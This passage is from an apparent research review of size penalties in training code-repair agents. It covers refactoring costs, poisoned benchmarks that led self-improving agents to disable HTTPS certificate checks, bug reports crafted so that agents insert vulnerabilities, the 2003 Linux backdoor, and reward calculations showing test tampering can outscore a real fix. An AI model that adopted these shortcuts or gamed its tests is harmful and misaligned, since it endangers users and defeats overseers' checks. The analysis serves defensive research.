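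Limits on files mainly block renames. If 40 files call a function, renaming it changes at least one line in each, so a two-file limit rules out the patch even though each edit is trivial. Limits on lines are more of an obstacle to consolidating duplicated logic. If three functions contain the same 20 lines, moving those lines into a shared helper deletes 60 lines and adds about 25. The program becomes 35 lines shorter, but the diff has 85 changed lines. Correcting one line in each copy instead produces a diff of only six changed lines, but leaves three copies to maintain.

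A size penalty can also favour treating a symptom over repairing its cause. Suppose a function sometimes returns nothing when its callers expect a list. Adding a check to the one caller that crashed may take two lines, while correcting the function and everything that relies on its old behaviour takes 20. If the tests exercise only that caller, the check earns the higher reward. The penalty sometimes favours repairing the cause instead, because adding checks to many callers can take more code. Luo and colleagues list such downstream repairs among the patterns that make patches unnecessarily long.

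When the intended behaviour changes, a correct patch fails tests that check for the old behaviour, so a ban on editing tests blocks correct fixes. Renaming a class or attribute can also break tests that use the old name.

### How large refactorings are

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactoring tasks taken from real commits in seven programming languages. The average reference patch changes 11.5 source files and 261.6 lines, plus 4.5 test files and 185.5 lines of tests. The tasks are deliberately large and come only from commits that also changed tests, but they still show what a size limit designed for bug fixes could exclude. About 32% of them change more than 200 lines, compared with less than 15% of the bug fixes in *SWE-Fixer*'s data. In one task, developers moved NASA's F Prime flight software to a new shared header file, which changed 244 files but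 only 1,105 lines, an average of fewer than five lines per file.

A team that tunes its limit on SWE-bench Verified would hardly notice the problem, because 86% of the tasks there change a single file.

Agents already tend to change too little when they refactor. The best model that Shi and colleagues tested resolved 41.2% of the tasks, and failed attempts consistently changed fewer files than the reference patch. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in 100 even larger tasks, which average 91.5 files and 2,605 changed lines. It scores a patch by the share of structural rules it satisfies, such as removing an old pattern or introducing a new one, and gives it zero if it breaks the tests.

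With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6%. When the instructions named only a general area to improve, no agent scored above 7.9% working directly from them. Agents scored low partly because they chose different refactorings from the developers, which may have been reasonable. But Thillen and colleagues also describe agents making "minimal, insufficient changes", such as adding a compatibility layer instead of updating hundreds of import statements. Asking GPT-5.2 to write a plan first raised its score to 15.1%. Planning also made the patches of three of the five agents two to three times larger, an increase that a size penalty would discourage.

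Agents do better on smaller refactorings. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) reports an 86% success rate for its best setup on RefactorBench tasks, whose reference solutions average 4.3 files. This score is not directly comparable with those from other benchmarks, which used different models and checks.

*CodeTaste* also suggests that clear instructions can keep an agent within scope without a size limit. When the task description was detailed, about half of the lines changed by the three strongest agents matched the structural rules, compared with 48.5% for the developers' own patches.

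### Refactoring mixed into bug fixes

An agent that only fixes bugs needs to refactor less often, but developers often refactor while fixing bugs. In *Refactoring Runaway* (2026), Tian, Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic refactoring detector on patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly a refactoring request. The detector found refactoring in 36.7% of the developers' patches and 21.4% of the patches by agents running on 12 older models. *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021) found refactoring in 24% of 809 bug-fixing commits from the Defects4J projects.

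Manual labelling gives a much lower figure. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), four people labelled every changed line in each of 3,498 commits. Only 7.8% of the commits contained refactoring in the program itself, and refactoring made up 3.7% of the program's changed lines. This method is stricter because a line counted as refactoring only if at least three people agreed, and for 14.3% of the program's changed lines, no three people chose the same label. Across all files, 39.6% of changed lines were in tests and 25.1% were part of the fix. A penalty on a developer's whole patch would therefore fall much more heavily on tests than on refactoring.

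Unrequested refactoring can do harm, which is an argument for some limit. Tian and colleagues found that it was associated with more compilation failures, but not with a significant difference in whether patches resolved the issue. In an extreme case, an agent asked to remove three lines of dead code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. A generous hard limit would have blocked that patch and still allowed most ordinary refactoring.

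Refactoring is also a normal part of agents' work. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects, nearly 90% of them by OpenAI's Codex. About 39% contained some refactoring. The paper classifies 26.1% of all the commits as deliberate refactoring, which is probably too high because it searched the commit messages for words as general as "add", "fix" and "change". In this group, just over half of the refactoring operations altered only the declaration of a class, method or field, for example by renaming a method. Such changes often require edits wherever other code uses that class, method or field.

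### Code that decays as agents extend it

The cost of avoiding refactoring may appear only after several rounds of changes. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write 36 programs in a total of 196 stages. Each new stage adds requirements, and the agent has to extend its own earlier code. To measure how far complexity becomes concentrated in a few functions, the researchers give every function a mass:

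mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 8, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the `main()` function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of creating a shared helper.

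Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories, where it rose in 53% of the project histories. The comparison is loose because the agents were writing programs from scratch, while many of the repositories were large, established projects. Prompts that discouraged bloated code produced cleaner programs but, on average, did not slow the decay. One such prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, while the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

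Orlanski and colleagues did not test a size penalty. It would probably increase erosion, because adding a branch to an existing function usually changes fewer lines than splitting the function up. Its effect on duplication is harder to predict. The penalty would encourage the agent to call existing helpers, which takes less code than copying their contents, but it would also discourage the agent from extracting new ones.

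### Refactoring after minimal-edit training

No published study appears to have measured whether minimal-edit training makes a model worse at refactoring. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude refactoring and new features from their scope. Their LiveCodeBench results can't show whether a model has become less likely to restructure existing code, because the benchmark's tasks involve writing new programs. Ke and colleagues tested PRepair only on bug repair.

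The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could test a model on RefactorBench or CodeTaste before and after minimal-edit training, measuring its success rate and how many of the necessary files it changes. Comparing it with a model trained on correctness alone would separate the effect of the size penalty from that of further training.

### Limiting the cost

One option is to apply the penalty only to certain types of task. In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, the median patch, depending on the model, was 16 to 19 lines for repairs and 646 to 1,976 lines for tasks that changed or extended a site. Since GRPO scores each task's rollouts separately, a pipeline can easily use different penalties for different tasks. For refactoring, however, the penalty must be zero, because under GRPO even a tiny penalty has full effect when every rollout passes. Someone also has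 to label the tasks, and many real requests combine a fix with restructuring. Even with correct labels, a habit learned on bug fixes could carry over to refactoring, much as Zhu and colleagues' training on Python bugs shortened repairs in Java.

Agents could also put refactoring in a separate commit, so that a size limit applies only to the fix. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025), which followed 27,450 refactorings in 12 open-source projects, offers some support for this. It found that code was often bug-prone when developers had mixed refactoring with other changes in one commit. But a refactoring that was the only one in its commit also often introduced bugs, so smaller, more orderly commits are not automatically safe. A training pipeline would also have to grade the two commits separately instead of grading only the final patch.

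BugBuilder, the tool behind the 2021 study of Defects4J, can already do part of this separation. It detects the refactorings in a developer's commit and reapplies them separately, leaving a commit with only the fix. The same step could keep refactoring from counting towards a size penalty. But BugBuilder detects only eight kinds of refactoring, and the step increased the share of fixes the tool could extract by just 11%.

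Shortening the patch after generation lets the repair model make large edits while it works. Tian and colleagues built a selective version of this, in which a language model checks each refactoring in a finished patch and removes or repairs those that seem unnecessary or unsafe. The average share of patches that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%, and 2.8% of previously unresolved patches passed all their tests.

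Less selective tools could remove refactoring that the developer wanted. RECAP is trained on examples to strip refactoring from fixes and to prefer one local change over edits in several places. Mathai and colleagues define the ideal pruned patch as the shortest one derived from the agent's patch that still correctly satisfies the task. For a pure refactoring task checked only by existing tests, the shortest patch is again an empty one.

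## Harmful changes of one or two lines

Any size limit that allows a one-line fix also allows a one-line backdoor. A size penalty can still discourage harmful code that is unnecessary, because the patch is shorter without it. But an attacker who controls the tests can make the harmful line necessary to pass them, and one who controls only the bug report can make the line look like part of the task.

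### A benchmark that requires the flaw

Roesner and Kohno used their poisoned download tasks to attack three research systems that improve themselves over several generations. In each generation, the system attempts a set of coding tasks, reads the record of its attempts and rewrites part of its own software to score higher. These rewrites change only the agent's instructions and tools, not the language model's weights.

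The attacker controls only the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno wrote two versions of it, each with five tasks that involve reading data from an HTTPS address. The only difference is that the test servers present trusted certificates in one version and untrusted certificates in the other, poisoned version. This difference doesn't appear in the task descriptions, but an agent that fails the poisoned tests sees error messages that point to the certificate check. With Python's standard library, turning off the check can take as little as one extra line and one extra argument.

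The first system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), writes new tools for its coding agent. Its standard prompt discourages improvements that suit only particular tasks, and in early trials DGM never produced the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the prompt, which a real attacker could not do. The other two systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, edit the coding agent's instructions and needed no such change.

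Each evolved agent then solved ten new tasks three times. These tasks used ordinary public addresses with valid certificates and gave no reason to disable the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions disabled it, with one number per run.

| System | Model | Generations | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
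| | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0, 0 | not run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 | not run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

The attack either failed completely or worked every time. In DGM, gpt-oss-120b once wrote a tool that disabled the check by default, but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote safer tools in DGM, including one that searched for the missing certificates. In SICA, however, Sonnet 4.5 wrote an instruction to provide a way to disable the check "when needed", then disabled it on every new task. Using a capable model therefore did not reliably prevent the attack, and the surrounding system made a large difference.

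The contaminated agents also disabled the check in larger tasks where the download was incidental, such as fetching a user's picture or checking for a software update. Even when only the address showed that HTTPS was involved, they did so in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never did.

### Flaws that did not spread

The certificate-checking flaw was one of five that Roesner and Kohno first tried, and most of the others failed. In one of these, a function returns stored records without checking whether the user may see them. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent already left out that check in six of ten attempts on the clean tasks, so poisoned tests could add little. Two models each made 40 proposals for new tools, and none of the proposals contained this flaw.

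Another flaw was passing untrusted text to `eval()`, which runs it as code. The agents did this in every poisoned task, but when they proposed a reusable tool for the job, they almost always specified a safe version.

A deliberate backdoor also spread poorly. It made a program return all its records whenever a request contained a certain keyword. When the tests merely allowed the backdoor, it never appeared in solutions to new tasks. When they required it, one of two DGM runs with Qwen3.5-397B put it in 12 of 30 solutions, but SICA and Hyperagents did not adopt it. The agents tended to treat the keyword as specific to the program they were working on.

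The attack worked better with two other flaws. Like disabling the certificate check, both are familiar shortcuts that cause no visible failure on ordinary tasks. The first is skipping signature verification on JSON Web Tokens, which programs often use to identify users. After poisoning, this flaw appeared in 43 of 48 new solutions from DGM, 15 from SICA and 35 from Hyperagents. The second is loading a configuration file with `yaml.unsafe_load`, which can let the file run code, instead of `yaml.safe_load`. DGM did this in all 30 solutions, while the other two systems often switched to a loader of intermediate safety.

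In all these experiments, every task in the benchmark was poisoned. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among many clean ones would be enough, which is the more likely situation in a large training set.

### Clean benchmarks and reviewers

An obvious remedy is to continue the process with clean tasks. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and evolved it further on four different benchmarks. The table again shows how many of 30 solutions to new tasks disabled the certificate check.

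| Later benchmark | DGM, Qwen3.5 | SICA, Qwen3.5 | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Similar tasks that penalise the flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect because code that skips the check also passes them. The general security benchmark did penalise the flaw in its certificate task, but that task didn't mention HTTPS, so the agents sometimes solved it without triggering the harmful behaviour. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the original poison helped much. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA made the instruction conditional, and DGM added a safe tool but kept the harmful one.

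Review by other models was also unreliable. SICA's committee of three model-based reviewers approved the harmful instructions. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the component that proposes changes had flagged its own instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional. The reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the instruction stayed as it was.

When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer told to veto security problems, it approved the harmful change in the first generation, partly because strict checking would make the agent fail the tests. Half of the new solutions were vulnerable. In the next generation the reviewer objected, and all of the new solutions were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that the system enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

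Wording the task more carefully didn't reliably help either. A contaminated Hyperagents agent still disabled the check in a function named `secure_fetch`. Ordinary code scanners should easily find a flaw this blatant, but subtler flaws would be harder to detect.

### The smallest patch is relative to the tests

A size penalty looks for the smallest patch that passes. If *P*(*T*) is the set of patches that pass the tests *T*, and *s*(*p*) is the size of patch *p*, the ideal result is

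*p*\* = the patch in *P*(*T*) with the smallest *s*(*p*)

The tests alone determine which patches are in *P*(*T*), and the penalty only ranks them. If every patch in the set switches off the certificate check, so does the smallest. Increasing the penalty cannot change that unless it is so large that failing the tests scores higher than passing them.

The penalty can even select the worst of the passing patches. Suppose one patch switches off the check for every address, while another does so only for the test server. Both pass, but only the first would do damage on public websites. The second is longer because it needs an extra condition, so the penalty favours the first.

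Comparing the patch with a known fix does not help if the attacker also supplied the fix. In the poisoned benchmark, the reference solution has to disable the check to pass its own tests. An agent that copies this solution has an excess edit distance of zero, while an agent that adds the safer condition instead has a positive distance.

The extra argument is unnecessary on clean tasks, so a size penalty there might weaken a habit that the clean tests alone left in place. Nobody appears to have tested this.

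The penalty would work only if the model sometimes wrote the safe version, because GRPO can reinforce only what appears in a group of rollouts. If a model disabled the check in 28 of 30 attempts, as DGM did after further clean tasks, the chance that a group of eight contained at least one safe attempt would be 1 − (28/30)⁸, or about 42%. If it disabled the check every time, there would be no safe attempt to reinforce. A reviewer or a security test can reject a harmful patch even when the model has produced no safe alternative.

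### Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, studied attackers who can only submit a bug report. Their method, SWExploit, rewrites a genuine report so that a repair agent fixes the bug and also adds a vulnerability. The project's tests still pass because they never trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers tested three agents running on older Claude and Gemini models, in 12 combinations, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks. In most of the tests, the vulnerability let an attacker run commands on the computer. The share of bug-fixing patches that also contained the vulnerability ranged from 71% to 91%, compared with at most 20% for earlier attack methods.

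The 91% figure comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only about 33 of the 300 bugs in that setting, so it amounts to roughly 30 vulnerable patches. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 135 bugs, and 87% of those patches were vulnerable.

In these percentages, a patch counts as vulnerable if a code scanner flagged it and other code called the flagged function. Chen and colleagues also tried to trigger the flaw with inputs they wrote by hand. This worked for 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination, with a median of about 42%. The true figures may be higher because the team could not try every possible input.

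Those models are now old, but Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They wrote 750 misleading reports for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, covering five kinds of vulnerability. Between 48.5% and 54.0% of all attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the intended flaw.

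The two studies calculate their main rates differently, so those rates don't necessarily show an improvement on the older models. Among patches that pass, the rates in the newer study are 83% for GPT-5-Mini, 74% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 76% for DeepSeek-R, about the same as for the older models. Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already worked on another agent, which favours the attack. None of the three models is a current frontier model.

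The original SWExploit reports were much less effective on these models, leading to a vulnerable passing patch in only 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. The drop is weak evidence that newer models resist the attack, because Chen and colleagues had tailored each report to a particular agent, while Trad and colleagues reused the reports on different agents and had to reconstruct them for four of the five vulnerabilities.

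The bad patches were hard to detect. Of the successful attacks in the newer study, the code scanner Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% and another scanner, Bandit, flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. The best detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given the bug report, the patch and the scanner's findings, classified 75.8% of cases correctly.

Many of these vulnerabilities take more than two lines because the patch adds a helper function and a call to it. In one example, the agent fixed a bug in the astronomy library Astropy and added a helper that runs whatever command it finds in an environment variable. A size penalty would count those lines. Reverting each block of the patch in turn and rerunning the tests might also expose them, since the tests would pass without them.

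But an agent working on a new bug receives no reward that could discourage the addition, and has only the habits it learned in training. Minimal-edit training teaches a model to leave out changes that the task does not need, but a misleading report presents the harmful code as necessary. Neither study tested a model trained this way, so it is unclear whether such a model would be any harder to deceive.

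### One equals sign in the Linux kernel

A person, not an agent, made the best-known attempt to hide a backdoor in two lines. In 2003, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept its master source code in a system called BitKeeper. A public server held a second copy for people who preferred an older system, CVS. On 4 November, someone added these lines to a function in the CVS copy that lets a program wait for another to finish:

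`if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))`
`    retval = -EINVAL;`

As Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains, even an expert could mistake this code for ordinary error checking. It seems to return an error if a program passes an unusual combination of options while running as root, the all-powerful user whose ID is 0. But in C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one. The code uses `=`, so it sets the user ID to 0 and gives root access to any program that calls the function with those options.

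The second line never runs, because C treats the result of assigning 0 as false. It is there only to make the first line look like a normal check. One more equals sign would have turned the assignment into a comparison, leaving the code pointless but harmless.

McVoy (2003) reported in *BK2CVS problem*, a thread on the kernel developers' mailing list, that his company BitMover copied the master code to the public server and compared checksums of the two copies every night. This comparison exposed the change, which nobody had found by reading the code. It flagged one file, whose latest history entries also lacked the pointer to a recorded change that the copying process normally adds.

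McVoy posted the two lines, and another participant, Chad Kitching, pointed out that they changed the user ID, which McVoy said he had missed. McVoy had already restored the correct file, less than 24 hours after the comparison flagged it. Lemos (2003), in *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled*, reported that the entries appeared under the name of a developer who said he had not made them. It is still not known who did.

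The participants disagreed about how dangerous the attempt was. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that the change could not have reached a release, because he accepted code only through emailed patches and BitKeeper, and the people who merged code with BitKeeper did not use the CVS copy. McVoy thought a CVS user could have sent in a patch that included the backdoor without knowing it. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, warned that someone might hide a similar change among plausible ones in a patch presented as a bug fix, which is the scenario closest to a coding agent's hidden addition.

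Patch size would have been misleading. The harmful revision added two lines, while the legitimate one before it had added 11 and removed five. The checksums worked because BitMover had a trusted copy of the file. An agent's patch is new code, so no trusted copy of it exists. The closest equivalent is a reference patch, which new work doesn't have.

### Why size is a poor measure of harm

The effect of a change depends on where it is in the code. Two of the incidental tasks that Roesner and Kohno gave their contaminated agents were fetching a user's picture and installing a software package. Disabling the certificate check takes the same few tokens in both, but someone who intercepts the connection can replace a picture in the first task and may be able to replace the software being installed in the second. The Linux backdoor was so serious because any program on the computer could call the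 altered function, whereas the same slip in code that formats a report might only print a wrong number.

A patch can also do harm by leaving code out. In three of the five flaws that Roesner and Kohno first tried, the vulnerable code is shorter than the safe code. The safe version of their function for returning stored records has eight lines in its body, including the check on restricted records, and the vulnerable version has two. In another function, which follows web redirects, checking every new address takes seven lines and checking only the first takes two. If the tests never ask for a restricted record or redirect to a forbidden address, both versions pass and a size penalty favours the vulnerable one. Removing parts of a patch to see whether the tests still pass cannot reveal a missing check.

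Current agents make this kind of omission without an attacker. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed sections of code from five C and C++ projects at places with known memory-safety flaws, then asked agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write the missing code. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was less secure, for instance because it lacked a check that data fits into the memory reserved for it. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure.

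When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the agents were asked to explain their choice instead, 76.5% of the explanations cited following similar code elsewhere. An instruction to follow the project's existing style made the problem worse, and a warning about security reduced it but didn't eliminate it. This is a concern for minimal-edit training, which also teaches a model to rely on the existing code. However, preserving old lines differs from imitating them in new ones, and the study did not test models trained for small edits.

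An attacker can also adapt to any limit on patch size. If the limit is 20 lines and the fix takes three, the attacker has 17 left for other code. Even if the limit equals the length of the fix, the attacker can add code to the corrected line, as in patch C. Replacing `yaml.safe_load` with `yaml.unsafe_load` adds no lines or tokens. An attacker who needs more space can spread the code over several patches, since the limit applies to each one separately.

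## Four patches scored under each rule

The four patches from the opening example all target the same bug, but the rules score them differently. The bug is a minus sign that should be a plus sign, in a function of 12 lines and 100 tokens.

- Patch A corrects the sign.
- Patch B corrects it but rewrites 8 of the 12 lines, with 45 token edits in all.
- Patch C corrects it and adds `, verify=False` to the same line, which switches off the certificate check.
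- Patch D leaves the function alone and changes the expected value in the test.

The scores below come from applying the published formulas to these invented patches, not from an experiment. The bug is a typical size for the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, but the function is shorter than the 20-line minimum in CROCODIL, the method of Zhong and colleagues.

### Scores under three rewards

Where patch D has two figures, the first applies if the altered test counts and the second if the grader restores the original test.

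| Rule | A: fix only | B: rewrite | C: fix and harmful argument | D: altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' reward | 0.10 | −0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 or −0.20 |
| PRepair's edit cost (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0 |
| CROCODIL's reward | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.92 or 0.55 |

Zhu and colleagues' reward for a passing repair is 0.1 minus its excess distance. Patch A has no excess, so it earns 0.1. If patch B leaves the function at 100 tokens, its distance is 0.45 and its excess is 0.44, so it earns −0.34, less than the −0.2 for a failed repair. If its other 44 edits only add tokens, the longer function reduces the distance, but the reward is still just below −0.2. Patch C makes five token edits in a function that grows to 104 tokens. Its excess is 0.038, so it earns 0.062, not much less than patch A.

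Patch D has a negative excess because the unchanged function is closer to the faulty code than the reference patch is. If the altered test counts, D scores 0.11, more than the reference patch's 0.1. In a group of eight A's and eight D's, the average is 0.105, so each D has an advantage of +0.005 and each A −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, would turn these into +1 and −1. The incentive to tamper also grows with the size of the reference patch. If a bug requires changing 40% of the function, the reference patch still scores 0.1, but tampering scores 0.5.

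The models trained with these rewards could not edit the tests. If an agent can edit them, a size penalty can reward tampering with the tests more than a correct fix.

Restoring the test file stops patch D, but an agent might get the same result by preventing the test from running. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, guards against both. Its grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under a user account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward file. A step earns zero if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

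Another option is to stop rewarding inaction. *PreciseCoder* (2026) argues that edit size is only weakly correlated with passing the tests, so optimising it makes repairs smaller but less often correct. The method instead adds precision (how much of the edit was needed) and recall (how much of the needed correction the edit made) to the test reward. Patch D should get no credit for recall, because it corrects nothing. Models trained this way also left 47% to 52% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 31% to 37% before training and 19% to 31% after training on tests alone.

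Ke and colleagues count PRepair's edit cost in lines. The cost is 1/12 for both patch A and patch C, because the harmful argument in C is on a line that the fix already changes. If a group of eight contains two of each patch, all eight pass, and the penalty coefficient is 0.05, the advantages are +0.46 for A, −1.72 for B, +0.46 for C and +0.79 for D. Training therefore discourages the rewrite (B), reinforces the harmful patch (C) exactly as much as the clean one (A), and reinforces tampering (D) the most.

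Restoring the original test makes Patch D fail, but it also switches off the size penalty, because the pass rate falls to six out of eight, below PRepair's threshold of 0.8. Patches A, B and C all get +0.58, so the rewrite is no longer at a disadvantage.

CROCODIL multiplies characters by lines, so it is very strict about small fixes. Patch A changes one character on one line, so its size is 2 × 2 = 4. Patch C changes 15 characters, so its size is 16 × 2 = 32, eight times that of the developer's edit, and its reward falls to 0.27. Patch B's reward is close to zero if its edits come to about 200 characters. Patch D fixes nothing, but with the original test restored it still earns 0.55 because its code builds and passes its old tests. That is twice the reward of patch C, which fixes the bug but adds 14 characters, even if those characters are harmless.

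This strictness disappears on larger tasks. Suppose the developer changed 300 characters on 10 lines, and the agent makes an edit of the same size but adds `, verify=False` to one of those lines. The ratio becomes

(315 × 11) / (301 × 11) = 1.047

The 14 characters that multiplied the size of the one-character fix by eight now raise it by about 5%, and the reward falls from 0.752 to 0.743. On a separate line, they would raise the ratio by 14%. The formula therefore penalizes an addition less when it is inside the fix, where a reviewer is also less likely to notice it.

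### Additions that every rollout shares

Any penalty that compares rollouts only with each other has a blind spot. Let *s*ᵢ be the size of rollout *i* and suppose that every rollout contains the same addition of size *a*. The mean size rises by *a* and the standard deviation does not change, so

((*s*ᵢ + *a*) − (mean(*s*) + *a*)) / std(*s*) = (*s*ᵢ − mean(*s*)) / std(*s*)

If all eight rollouts are patch C, they have the same size and the same reward, so every advantage is zero whether the addition is four tokens or four hundred.

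GRPO does not penalize patch C when the whole group consists of it, even if each patch is compared with a reference. CROCODIL's size score adapts GR3, a method that compares an answer's length with its group's average. Zhong and colleagues replaced that average with the size of the developer's edit, so a group made up entirely of patch C gets low scores. But GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, and the low scores cancel out. The same happens with Zhu and colleagues' reward when all 16 repairs are patch C. If eight are patch C and eight fail, each C gets an advantage of +0.13, so training still reinforces the harmful argument. A clean fix in its place would get +0.15.

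The penalty has an effect only in groups that contain both versions. Suppose half of eight otherwise identical rollouts include the addition. With the simple size penalty, the clean ones get +1 and the others −1. If seven of the eight include it, the single clean rollout gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. The signal for a clean rollout is therefore strongest when it is the only one in its group, but a model that almost always includes the addition rarely produces a group with any clean rollouts.

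Because PRepair counts edits in lines, its penalty also cannot distinguish patch A from patch C in a mixed group. If four rollouts are patch A and four are patch C, all eight have the same edit cost.

Finer credit assignment does not separate them either. Li and colleagues' method, BoostAPR, divides a patch's reward among runs of changed lines, then divides each run's share equally among its tokens. In patch C, the corrected sign and the word `verify` are in the same run, so they get equal credit.

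One possible remedy is to include a clean reference patch when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight copies of patch C and one of patch A, each copy of C would get −0.35 instead of zero. None of the three rewards in the table does this, and it would require a reference that the attacker had not supplied.

### What an addition earns and costs

The fate of an addition depends on what the tests pay for it and what the penalty charges. Let *g* be the extra test reward that the addition earns, *a* its size and λ the weight of the size penalty. A patch with the addition scores higher than the same patch without it if

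*g* > λ · *a*

In an honest test suite, a hidden addition earns no reward, so *g* is zero and any penalty that counts the addition lowers the patch's score. The same applies to useful code that no test covers, such as a security check.

A poisoned test suite can make the whole reward depend on the addition. Roesner and Kohno wanted a stealthier benchmark that did not explicitly reward the vulnerability, but found in early trials that the most effective tests forced the agent to include it. In the condition, *g* is small if the addition merely appears in the training tasks and as large as possible if the tests require it.

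In Zhu and colleagues' reward, λ is 1 and a passing repair with no excess scores 0.3 more than a failed one. On a poisoned task, `, verify=False` therefore gains 0.3 and loses 0.038. λ would have to be about 8 to cancel that gain, but an honest repair with the same number of unnecessary tokens would then also score no better than a failure. PRepair cannot cancel the gain from passing, whatever the size of the patch, because its largest deduction is 0.05 and a pass adds 1.

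The penalty also depends on the surrounding code. The same four tokens would add a penalty of about 0.004 in a 1,000-token function, and no further penalty in a patch already at BoostAPR's cap.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned only some of the training tasks. If the model cannot tell which ones and either always or never includes the addition, including it increases the average reward when the poisoned share of tasks exceeds λ*a*/*g*. For the 100-token function, that threshold is 0.038/0.3, or about one task in eight. For the 1,000-token function, it is about one in 75. Under a line count that does not penalize the addition, a single poisoned task is enough.

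Dividing by the standard deviation changes this calculation. If half of the otherwise identical rollouts contain the addition, that half gets −1 on a clean task and +1 on a poisoned one, whatever the penalty weight. The addition would then spread only if more than half the tasks were poisoned. The threshold would be lower in real training, because failures and other differences in length would hide a four-token difference on many of the clean tasks. A model that can recognise the poisoned tasks could also use the addition only on those. No experiment appears to have tested these thresholds.

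### The constraints compared

In the table below, the two columns on hidden additions apply only if the tests don't require the addition. If they do, none of these constraints removes it.

A "separate" addition forms its own block of changed lines, and a "merged" addition is on a line the fix already changes. The row on removing blocks refers to the method of Goel and colleagues. If the altered test counts, this method would even classify patch D as needed, because the original test fails when restored.

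The row on shortening refers to RECAP, the system by Luo and colleagues, who did not test it on harmful additions. The entry for protected tests covers only known forms of tampering. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so the protection needs regular updates.

| Constraint | Bulky rewrites | Test tampering | Separate hidden additions | Merged hidden additions | Legitimate refactoring |
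|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty in lines | Discourages | Can favour it | Discourages, unless all rollouts share it | No effect | Discourages |
| Size penalty in tokens | Discourages | Can favour it | Discourages, unless all rollouts share it | Discourages slightly, unless all rollouts share it | Discourages |
| Ratio to the developer's edit | Discourages | Can favour it | Weak on large tasks | Very weak on large tasks | Tolerates edits near the developer's size |
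| Hard limit on lines or files | Blocks those above the limit | Allows short test edits | Allows those within the limit | No effect on short additions | Blocks large changes |
| Protected tests | No effect | Blocks known forms | No effect | No effect | Can block changes that require new tests |
| Removing blocks and rerunning tests | Misses rewrites in one block | Needs protected tests | Flags them among many harmless blocks | Misses them | Can flag it as unneeded |
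| Shortening the finished patch | Shortens them | Needs protected tests | May remove them; untested | May remove them; untested | Can remove it |
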